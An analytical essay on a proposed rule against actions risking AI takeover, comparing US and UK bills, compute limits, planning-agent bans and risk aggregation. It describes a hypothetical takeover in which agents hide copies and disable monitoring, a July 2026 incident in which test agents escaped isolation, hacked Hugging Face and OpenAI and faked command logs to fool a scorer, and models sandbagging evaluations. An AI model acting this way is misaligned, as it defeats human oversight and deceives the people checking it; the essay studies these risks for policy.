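# Should humanity forbid actions that could lead to AI takeover? The proposed rule and the "better us than them" argument

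## What the proposed rule says and the ideas it rests on

The proposed takeover rule would forbid any person, company or state from taking an action that carries too high a risk of AI takeover. It would join the basic rules by which people live together and rank with the rules against killing, so neither expected profit nor a rival's progress would excuse breaking it.

The proposed rule forbids actions that risk an AI takeover, even if no takeover follows. That makes it more like a ban on drunk driving than a ban on killing, since a drunk driver breaks the law even if he gets home without hitting anyone. The rule has to cover risk because nobody would be in a position to punish a takeover that humans could not reverse.

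The nearest published proposal is by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) argues that humanity should choose not to train neural networks that outdo nearly everyone at a wide range of tasks, "not now, perhaps not ever," and that governments should enforce this with hard limits on the computation used to train and run them. His target is roughly what other authors call superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But his ban is based on a system's capabilities rather than the danger of takeover. Someone convinced that a particular superhuman system was safe could therefore accept the takeover rule and reject Aguirre's ban. A company could also, in principle, break the takeover rule with a weaker system by putting it in charge of something that nobody could later take back.

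### What counts as a takeover

AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future, by force, deception or gradual transfer, in a way humans cannot reverse. Aguirre distinguishes between losing control *of* machines and losing control *to* them. Takeover is a permanent loss of the second kind. A factory robot that swings its arm through a wall is out of control, but it has not taken over the factory.

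An AI takeover could seem sudden to humans even if the AIs had prepared for it for months. Suppose that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) do most of the work inside a leading AI company. Some of them set up a hidden copy of themselves on the company's computers, disable the monitoring that would have found it, and tamper with the training of the next models so that those models cooperate. The company sells the new models to armies, banks and power companies. One week the models stop following instructions, and the engineers who try to shut them down find that they no longer have the passwords.

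It could also come with no break-in and no moment of defeat. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out the gradual version in five steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

1. AI systems become much better than humans at making decisions.
2. People therefore hand most decisions over to them, wherever competence matters.
3. The systems can also take decisions that nobody handed over, since better judgement lets them manipulate the situation.
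4. Once AI systems make most decisions, humans have lost control of the future.
5. A future that humans do not control will be bad by human values.

The takeover is complete at the fourth step, provided humans cannot go back. The fifth step is a separate claim that this would be bad, which some people deny.

The main objection, which AI Impacts records alongside the argument, is that people already own a lot of software that does its job far better than they could, and it has not disempowered them. A driver who uses a navigation program, for example, still chooses the destination. The objection holds as long as people can tell when the software is doing badly and take the job back, and the dispute is over whether that will stay true. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whom AI Impacts quotes, compares humanity's position to that of an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must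 hire an adult to run it. The child can interview applicants and read their references, but has no good way to tell an honest manager from one who merely interviews well.

The definition excludes disasters in which a person uses AI to seize power. If a general used obedient AI to make himself ruler of the world, that would not be an AI takeover, because the systems would still be doing what a human told them to do.

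### Why an AI system might seek control

Most arguments for the rule assume that some future AI will be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect misalignment to be the default for AI that matches humans and can carry out long-term plans in the real world. They define misalignment a little more broadly, as the pursuit of goals that humans do not desire, and infer conflict from it much as one would infer conflict from the clashing aims of two states.

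By this reasoning, an AI that plans ahead would seek control as a means to almost any goal its owners would object to, even if it hated no one. Once the owners noticed, they would try to correct it or switch it off, and either would leave the goal unmet. A plan that removes their ability to intervene therefore serves the goal better than one that leaves it in place. Money, computing power and extra copies of itself would also help the AI achieve nearly any goal.

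The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that the urge to dominate is a product of natural selection, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. But the argument above relies on planning, not on an urge. A stronger doubt is about the premise that AI systems will have stable long-range goals. They may have only a large collection of trained habits that never add up to a plan against their owners. Salib and Goldstein also go too far in writing that leading AI researchers agree that the conflict could turn catastrophically violent. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long denied that AI would want control. Still, a rule about risk does not require certainty, only a chance large enough to matter.

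### Three things people mean by "social contract"

Supporters of such a rule sometimes describe it as an amendment to the social contract, meaning the basic rules that people accept, or would have reason to accept, in order to live together. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) compares AI governance with the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick, and distinguishes tacit, explicit and hypothetical consent. Amending the contract would involve something different for each kind of consent.

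Consent is tacit when the social contract is a set of shared norms that nobody drafted. *Social Contract* (2026), a short essay on a personal blog, describes historical social contracts as working arrangements that settle after a large change in how a society creates value, and says AI is forcing another such change. Amending this kind of contract means changing what people will tolerate, so that engineers refuse certain projects, investors avoid them, and those who go ahead lose their standing. Cloaking Inequity's *AI Code Red* (2026) tries to start such a norm. It lists ten "keys" that humanity should never hand to a machine. The first is the decision that a human being must die, and the article counts an AI that uses its own budget to hire a killer as making that decision.

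Aguirre argues that humanity has given up technologies before, citing human cloning, changes to the human germ line (DNA that children inherit) and advanced bioweapons. The norm against changing the germ line was enforced, but only after someone broke it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. Colleagues around the world condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison, but the girls had already been born. A norm that works mainly by disgracing people afterwards is poorly suited to preventing an AI takeover, which might leave no one able to enforce it. Aguirre notes that polls show a strong majority against building machines smarter than humans, but that when he wrote, this view was rare among people who work on AI, who are the ones in a position to break the rule.

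Explicit consent means a law or a treaty, and amending it means changing its text by a set procedure on a specific date. A November 2023 essay from Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, suggests adding a set of human-machine rules to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty in force since 1976. The example mainly shows how difficult this would be. An amendment to the covenant needs the approval of the General Assembly and acceptance by two thirds of the member states, and it binds only the states that accept it. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so a takeover rule added there would not bind the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models.

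In the hypothetical sense, the agreement is imagined. A philosopher pictures people settling the terms on which they will live together, and uses that agreement to test rules. Contractualism is the family of moral theories that work this way: a rule passes if those bound by it could agree to it, or if none of them could reasonably reject it. Nobody can amend an imaginary agreement by voting. But a supporter of the takeover rule can argue that the test that already justifies a ban on killing now justifies this rule too, because the facts have changed and a few hundred people in a handful of companies can put everyone else at risk. If that argument works, it gives people a reason to want the norm and the treaty, but both would still have to be established.

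### Two meanings of "better us than them"

Both sides of the dispute use the slogan "better us than them", because "them" can mean machines or other people. In the "better us than them" argument proper, "them" means machines. The argument is that humans have good reason to keep control of the future, and it supports the takeover rule. Its sharpest opponents are successionists, who think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for machines to replace humans as the leading form of intelligence.

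When "them" means a rival company or country, the slogan is the race argument that if someone will build dangerous AI anyway, it had better be our side. This is usually an argument for going ahead. The magazine Naked Punch quotes a blunt version from Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, and his co-author, who grant that the risks of AI development have never been greater but still want to build "sharp tools". The magazine, which is hostile to them, accuses them of ignoring misaligned AI altogether. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, Senator Mark Warner takes a milder view, saying that America needs to win the AI race but will not do so with "no guardrails at all".

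People can easily confuse the two meanings. A minister who says "better us than them" about a foreign laboratory may feel that he is also defending humanity, and he may be right if the foreign laboratory is careless and his own is not. But the race argument rests on the assumption that whoever builds the system first will control it. If the system is misaligned, winning the race only determines which country the trouble starts in.

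The takeover rule and the slogan "better us than them" have no known common source. Both positions are pieced together from the work of several authors, and nobody has a good claim to have coined either.

The worry about machines is by far the older of the two. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then running a sheep farm in New Zealand, published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. He argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals, and that humans would end up being to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and he added that if people found this impossible, it only proved that their servitude had already begun. It is hard to say how seriously he meant this. Alan Turing, a mathematician and a founder of computer science, took up the idea in a 1951 talk. He said that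 once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers, and "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", a sentence that Aguirre quotes near the start of his essay. Turing referred to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had reworked his letter, but did not propose a ban.

### The July 2026 break-in

For most of the time since Butler, this argument concerned machines that nobody had built. In July 2026 it became a practical question. OpenAI was running several models through ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. The company had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. But as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts, they used a shared store of software packages as a message board, exploited flaws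 in the store to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. No human had told them to. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack. Others read the board, called the activity unethical in their logged reasoning and left. From 13 July the agents attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led to the investigation that ended the activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses how many earlier signals the company missed, and OpenAI admits in its technical report that one of its teams had observed message-board activity around 26 May.

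People lost control of the machines in this incident, but the machines did not take over. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI later stopped the test runs and quarantined the main model. The agents' aim was also very small. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test. But METR later read about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer that they expected to check their methods. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do this. The models were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. The company says, based on its own test, that its normal ChatGPT set-up can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

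The incident does bear on the argument about means and ends, though, because the agents collected passwords and administrator rights and got help from each other when only a test score was at stake. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained faked records of the commands an agent had run. In the cases METR saw, the logged reasoning about tampering was always about the scorer and never about deceiving people. But OpenAI limited the review. It fixed the dates METR could examine and could redact non-public information, and the review period ended on 13 July, six days before the agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's cluster.

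## Writing the rule: what exactly would be forbidden

Whether OpenAI's July test broke the takeover rule depends on how the rule is worded. A ban on causing an AI takeover would not have applied to the company, because no takeover followed, but a ban on making models better at breaking into computers might have stopped the company months earlier, while it was still training the models. Some of the wordings that politicians and researchers have proposed forbid an outcome, while others forbid a capability, an amount of computing power or a type of agent. One forbids superintelligence until its supporters can show that it is safe.

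Four cases bring out the differences:

- A company trains a general model larger than any before it.
- A company lets AI systems do its AI research, so that they choose the experiments, write the code and train the next model.
- A company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone can then download, run and alter it.
- A country hands decisions to AI one ministry or firm at a time, and nobody ever decides to hand over the whole.

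The last case comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), and it is the hardest to write a rule for.

### Forbidding the outcome

The simplest wording is "no one may cause an AI takeover". It forbids what people fear and never punishes harmless work, but it applies only after a takeover, which is too late.

Under this rule, it would also be hard to establish who caused a takeover. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, a stranger retrains the model to pursue money, and a bank connects the result to its payment system. Each of the three can blame the other two. Causation is even harder to establish when control is handed over gradually. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If forty ministries and firms have each given their decisions to AI, removing any one of them would not have prevented the takeover,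 so by that test none of them caused it.

The takeover rule avoids some of this by covering risk. But somebody has to estimate the risk of each action in advance, and the person best placed to do so is usually the one who wants to go ahead. A company that believes its next model is safe will train it, believing that it is following the rule. The other drafts replace that estimate, wholly or partly, with something an outsider can check.

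### Forbidding a capability: the American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit AI above a certain level of ability. News reports disagree about the level, apparently because the sponsors changed their description during September 2026. Their earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, replaced "match or exceed" with "exceeds" and the broad range of tasks with "most domains". An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also uses "exceeds", so the later wording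 is the better guide to what the sponsors introduced.

The confusion over dates has a similar origin. MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, but his office's press release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming". According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day.

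The change from "match" to "exceeds" matters because chatbots already on sale can match an ordinary adult at translation, summarising, programming and school mathematics, and a prosecutor could argue that this is a broad range of tasks. "Exceeds" sets a higher threshold, but nobody can tell how much higher without knowing whether the human in the comparison is a typical adult or the best specialist in each field. Someone would also have to list the domains before a court could decide what counts as "most" of them.

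The sponsors' summary includes a second test that avoids these problems. It covers any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. This is very close to the takeover rule. It would cover a system that was good enough at hacking and persuasion to seize a country, even if it was bad at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry. But this ability is hard to measure, because examiners cannot safely let a model try to overthrow a government, and a model that recognised it was being evaluated might do badly on purpose.

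A ban on capability also comes late for the company training a larger model, because developers learn most of what a model can do after they have trained it. By then the forbidden thing exists. The bill deals with this through a temporary pause based on computing power. The Standard reports that the House version would stop the training, modification and fine-tuning of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and its safety rules. (Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model.)

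The bill does better on AI research. It would restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence, and Casar said it would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the ban extends to acquiring and distributing superintelligence, so a company could not publish the weights of such a model. It might be allowed to publish a weaker model that strangers could then improve, depending on whether the bill kept the phrase "easily modified", which the later press release leaves out. The permanent ban would not stop a ministry from replacing its caseworkers with a mediocre program.

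Neither version has become law. Tom's Guide described the bill as still in committee in early November, and the Associated Press had reported from the start that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders intends to revive it in the new Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. That would give him another chance to change the definition.

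### Forbidding the steps towards it: the British bill

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons that the non-profit ControlAI had drawn up. ControlAI's May 2026 draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as AI that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft makes no comparison with human intelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes an almost identical definition from the introduced bill.

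Because this definition uses the word "can", a system would meet it as soon as it was able to do the damage, even if it had done none. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* is therefore only partly right to describe it as a definition by outcomes.

Since nobody can easily test for that either, the draft also forbids various steps towards it. It lists four "precursor skills":

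- attacking computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons

A person would commit an offence by intentionally working to develop superintelligence or make its development easier, including through work designed to materially improve one of these skills. Reckless work would also be an offence. If a developer's work had improved a skill, the court would presume a substantial risk, but the prosecutor would still have to show that a reasonable person would have stopped. The maximum penalty would be life imprisonment.

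The draft therefore doesn't limit the size of models. It would still cover much of the training of larger ones, because general models tend to improve at nearly everything as they grow, including hacking, a skill OpenAI's agents showed in July.

The draft's ban on improving precursor skills is too broad, because it would cover legitimate businesses. An online retailer would break it by improving an AI agent's ability to run a shop by itself, earn revenue and pay for its own servers. A security firm might break it by training a model to break into systems to find their weak points. Neither could defend itself by citing the intended benefits, because the draft excludes that defence. A regulator could decline to prosecute the retailer, but a sensible rule should not make ordinary shopkeepers liable to life in prison and depend on prosecutors' discretion to protect them.

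On AI research the draft is stricter than on anything else. Intentionally pursuing automated AI research is an offence by itself, whatever comes of it. But the offence covers only systems with "material autonomy", and a system lacks that autonomy if a person has approved its aims and methods before each main stage. An engineer who clicked "approve" on forty research plans an hour would arguably satisfy this. Elsewhere, in its definition of the precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". Copying those words into the clause on research would close most of the gap. (The drafting is rough in other ways too. The subsection that explains material autonomy refers the reader to itself.)

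The draft has no separate clause on publishing weights. Publishing a superintelligent model's weights would probably count as deploying it, and publishing a weaker model's weights could count as recklessly helping someone else to build superintelligence. But the draft exempts anything done wholly outside the United Kingdom, so a company in California could publish weights there and people in Leeds could download them the same afternoon.

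The definition would miss some gradual handovers, even though the word "displace" seems to cover them. If a tax office gave its decisions to a modest program, the definition would not apply, because the program could not seriously damage national security. The list of authorities also omits parliament and the courts, so a system that could sideline only judges would not qualify.

Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, although Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, found it open to narrower measures on national security. Private members' bills very rarely pass without government support. The second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on Friday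 13 November, and Mondaq expected little progress after that. It is not clear whether MPs reached the bill that day. Even if they did, a single MP could have stopped it by calling out "object" if it was still undebated at the end of the sitting.

### Limiting computing power

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, and engineers can estimate how many such operations a training run needs. A common rule of thumb is

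C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights the model uses at each step, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Aguirre's limits on training and running are based on this kind of count. The limit on running caps a model's speed, because a fast model can do in an afternoon what would take a human team months. In a later essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he suggested limits of 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running.

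*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft of a much stricter treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but sets its working limits by the number of operations used in training. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A single H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. A thousand of them would reach the ban in roughly a month, while a hobbyist with one would need about 80 years.

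Under a computing limit, a company planning the larger model can work out before training starts whether its plan is legal. The limit is much less useful in the other cases. AI systems can do research on how to train models even if no single training run exceeds the limit. Publishing weights and letting an existing model decide who gets a pension both take almost no computation. The limit would also catch a huge model that predicted the weather, even though it threatened nobody. The draft treaty allows exemptions in safe fields, but then an official has to judge what is safe, and the limit was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

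### Forbidding a type of agent

Computing power isn't directly connected to the main reason for expecting a takeover, which is that AI with long-range plans would seek control. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, therefore proposed forbidding AI that makes such plans. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to warn about loss of control.

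They define the target, a long-term planning agent, as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. Their central example is a reinforcement learning agent, which receives a numerical reward when it does well. A capable enough agent of this kind would work out that people could one day withhold the reward, and that it could collect more by preventing them from doing so. They therefore propose that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

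They do not think testing can replace the ban. A capable agent that recognised a test would have reason to behave well until the test ended. A test realistic enough to fool it would have to give it a real chance of escaping human control, so the test itself would carry the risk the examiners meant to measure.

This draft distinguishes cases that the others treat alike. The company could build a larger model that only predicted text, but could not then train it by reinforcement to pursue goals over months. The draft would forbid sufficiently capable AI systems that planned a research programme on their own, but not a program that corrected a researcher's code. Publishing the weights of a text predictor is harder to classify, because a stranger could turn it into a planner with further training. The controls on resources could cover that, but only if they applied to powerful models of every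 type, which would make the rule much less selective.

The bigger difficulty is the word "long". The agents in July were pursuing a test score, a goal only days away, and they still broke into two companies' networks. A rule about agents that plan over years could have missed them. Shortening the period would bring in ordinary business software that manages stock or schedules deliveries, unless "sufficiently capable" excluded it, and that phrase would need a definition too. The article leaves much of this to regulators, who would probably end up counting operations.

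### Banning by default

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is the shortest of the drafts. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both Turing Award winners, signed it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the statement in the draft of a separate bill on data centres.

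The statement adds a burden of proof. Under most criminal laws, people may do as they like until a prosecutor shows that they broke the law, but a company may not sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective. The statement would treat superintelligence like a new drug, so doubt would count against building it.

But a drug regulator can tell when somebody is selling a drug, and it is harder to tell when a company is developing superintelligence. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A company that trains a larger model or automates its research can always reply that it is only making a better assistant. So the statement cannot settle any of the four cases until someone adds a test from one of the other drafts. The American bill's pause could supply one, because it forbids all covered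 development above 10²⁵ operations until a regulator has rules in place.

### How the drafts compare

The table covers the permanent ban in the American bill and leaves out its temporary pause, which works like a computing limit.

| Draft | Larger general model | AI doing AI research | Publishing weights | Handover one office at a time | Harmless work it would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: "no one may cause an AI takeover" | Only after a takeover | Only after a takeover | Only after a takeover, with blame hard to assign | No, since no single act causes it | None |
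| American bill | Yes, once the model is too capable | Yes, if the system could help to create superintelligence | Yes, if the model is superintelligent | No | A superhuman system that only answers questions |
| British draft | Yes, in most cases, through the listed skills | Yes, unless a person approves each stage | Sometimes, and never if done wholly abroad | No | Better shop-running agents and security tools |
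| Computing limits | Yes, above the limit | No, without a separate ban on research | No | No | Very large scientific models, without an exemption |
| Long-term planning agents | No, if it only predicts text | Yes, if the system is a capable long-range planner | Partly, through control of resources | No, unless the systems are such planners | Capable planners with a safe design |
| October 2025 statement | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Safe superintelligence, until scientists agree that it is safe |

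### Why the checkable rules go out of date

The earlier a rule applies, the less directly it targets takeover itself. Drink-driving law includes both a direct rule and one based on a measurable limit. In England it is an offence to drive while unfit through drink, which is the real danger, and a separate offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, which the police can measure. The limit forbids driving by some people who would be safe at 85 milligrams and allows it by some who are dangerous at 70. Parliament accepted those errors because a blood-alcohol level is much easier to prove in court than unfitness to drive.

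The drink-driving limit works because alcohol affects drivers today much as it did in 1967, when the limit came in. A given amount of computing power, however, produces more capable models as training methods improve. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Less than two years later, DeepSeek's V3 outscored the original GPT-4 on most standard tests with around a sixth of the computation. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would have forbidden GPT-4 but allowed V3, the stronger model.

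Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes C₀ operations today would after t months take

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

After four years the exponent is −6, so the same model would need one sixty-fourth of the computation. A system that takes 10²⁵ operations now would take about 1.6 × 10²³, well below even the threshold for the ban in the draft treaty. The estimate is also very uncertain. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from five to fourteen months, so the computation needed could fall by a factor of between about 11 and nearly 800 in four years. No legislature could write a sensible schedule for lowering the limit in advance with that much uncertainty.

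The House bill would let the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year. That is better than a fixed number, though every company with a model just over the line would lobby to raise it. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also forbid research that makes training more efficient, since such research would slowly make the limit worthless. This is consistent, but while inspectors can easily check the limit by counting chips, the research ban would be very hard to check because a new training method can start as a few lines of algebra on a whiteboard.

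The other proxies have the same problem. Once the law lists four dangerous skills, developers will avoid raising their models' scores on the official tests of those four, and a fifth may turn out to matter more. A workable takeover rule would probably need a computing limit to stop dangerous training before it starts, capability tests to show when the limit has become too high or too low, and a definition of takeover so that officials know what the limit and tests are for. The British draft comes nearest to this combination, though it monitors computing power without limiting it, and its list of skills needs narrowing.

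### A clause for the gradual handover

None of these drafts properly covers a country that gradually hands control to AI, because they all target a dangerous system or a dangerous act. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose control without either. Institutions treat people reasonably well in part because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over this work, institutions lose a reason to care what people want, and people lose the power that comes from being able to withhold their labour. Competition speeds this up, since a firm that keeps slower human managers loses business to one that does not. The changes also reinforce each other. Companies that have grown rich on AI can fund political campaigns, and the politicians they support can then make it easier to expand the use of AI.

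Kulveit and colleagues expect formal rights to weaken once the state no longer depends on the people who hold them. If they are right, people might keep their votes and property but be unable to use them to take the decisions back. Oil monarchies, which rely on exports for revenue and tax their citizens lightly, are some evidence for this view. Norway is evidence against it, although it was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still depends on Norwegians to do nearly everything else.

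A clause against this kind of takeover would have to protect the ability to go back to working without AI. It could read, "No public body may hand a function to AI unless it can still perform that function without it." An inspector could check this by having the system switched off for a week. This wording is too broad, though. Banks screen thousands of card payments a second for fraud, which no staff of clerks could do, so the clause would need exceptions for work that humans never did or could not do by hand.

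The rule would also have to apply to all handovers combined. Each of forty ministries might pass the inspection by naming the same few hundred retired officials who could return in an emergency, and the plan would fail if all forty needed them at once. Bank regulators learned this in 2008, when banks that had looked sound individually turned out to be exposed to the same fall in house prices. Someone would have to add up what the country as a whole could still take back from AI, and have the power to refuse the forty-first handover even if it was no riskier than the first.

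## Setting the level of risk the rule tolerates

The takeover rule forbids actions that carry too high a risk of AI takeover, so somebody has to decide how much risk to allow. A ban on any action that "could lead to takeover" would, if taken literally, end most research in computing, because an engineer who designs a cheaper memory chip or a mathematician who finds a faster way to multiply matrices makes large models slightly cheaper to train. If the ban covered only projects that people expect to lose control of, it would forbid almost nothing, because hardly anyone starts a project with that expectation.

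### How small risks add up

Nobody has measured the risk of a takeover, so the figures in these examples are only illustrative. Take an action with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a takeover that would kill all of 8.2 billion people. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number who would die:

0.000001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200

If governments allowed a million actions that each had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, they should expect about one of them to do so. That averages 8,200 deaths per action, though any single action would kill either everyone or nobody. Few governments would license a factory that they expected to kill 8,200 people. This average overstates the harm if an AI that took control would leave people alive, but it also leaves out people who would otherwise have been born later.

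A limit on each action also says little about the total. If n actions each carry a probability p of takeover, and the outcome of one tells you nothing about the others, then

P(at least one takeover) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a thousand permitted actions each carry an independent 0.1% chance of leading to AI takeover, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total down to 1%, a regulator would have to limit each action's risk to about one in 100,000. So the regulator needs to limit the total risk and divide that limit among the actions it permits. Otherwise a company could split one dangerous project into a hundred steps and get each approved separately.

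### Why private judgement is not enough

Leaving the decision to developers can fail even if every developer cares only about the common good and, as supporters of this approach point out, has no wish to die. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on personal judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because only one of them needs to be too optimistic.

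Suppose ten developers could each build the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them builds it. With a hundred developers, that chance is over 99%. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

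Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. In the example, if at least two of the ten had to judge the system safe before anyone could build it, the chance of a mistake would fall from 40% to about 9%, and if six had to agree, it would fall to about three in a million. This is the best argument for having a collective rule rather than leaving the decision to each person's conscience, because it applies even if nobody is greedy or reckless.

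But the improvement depends on the developers making different mistakes. AI companies read the same papers and use similar tests, so if one company misses a danger, the others will probably miss it too. If all ten made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would be 5% with or without a vote. Outside examiners with their own methods would therefore add more protection than a committee of AI companies.

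A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, objects that the curse does not apply to all decision-makers. A developer who knows he is fallible can correct for it. If nine competent rivals have examined the same system and chosen not to go ahead, he should suspect that he has missed something, just as an experienced bidder lowers his bid. But a company with impatient investors has a strong incentive to conclude that its rivals are just timid.

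Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that the philosophers admit history does not clearly support conformity. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, for example, developed in vitro fertilisation after Britain's Medical Research Council had refused to fund them, and millions of people owe their lives to it. If Edwards and Steptoe had been wrong, though, the harm would have fallen on a small number of families, and other doctors could have stopped. The case for conformity is much stronger when one person's mistake would harm everyone and nobody could undo it.

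### What AI researchers estimate

In September 2026 AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers, with answers from December 2024. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

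The spread of answers matters more than the median. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the political writer Hanania evidently cites the same survey and adds that the least worried quarter of researchers gave 1% or less. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

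AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes one version of the question that asks only about the next 100 years, and another that asks only about disasters that result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The second version is the closest to AI takeover. In 2023 its median answer was 10%, while the median for the general question was 5%. These medians are inconsistent as a group judgement, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI might ruin humanity. However, different people answered each version, so no individual necessarily gave inconsistent answers.

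Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised how the 2023 round framed the question. In that round, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which gives AI Impacts a fairly good answer to the suspicion that worried people produced the result. It is harder to correct for the people missing from the sample. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, where the companies building the most powerful models now publish less.

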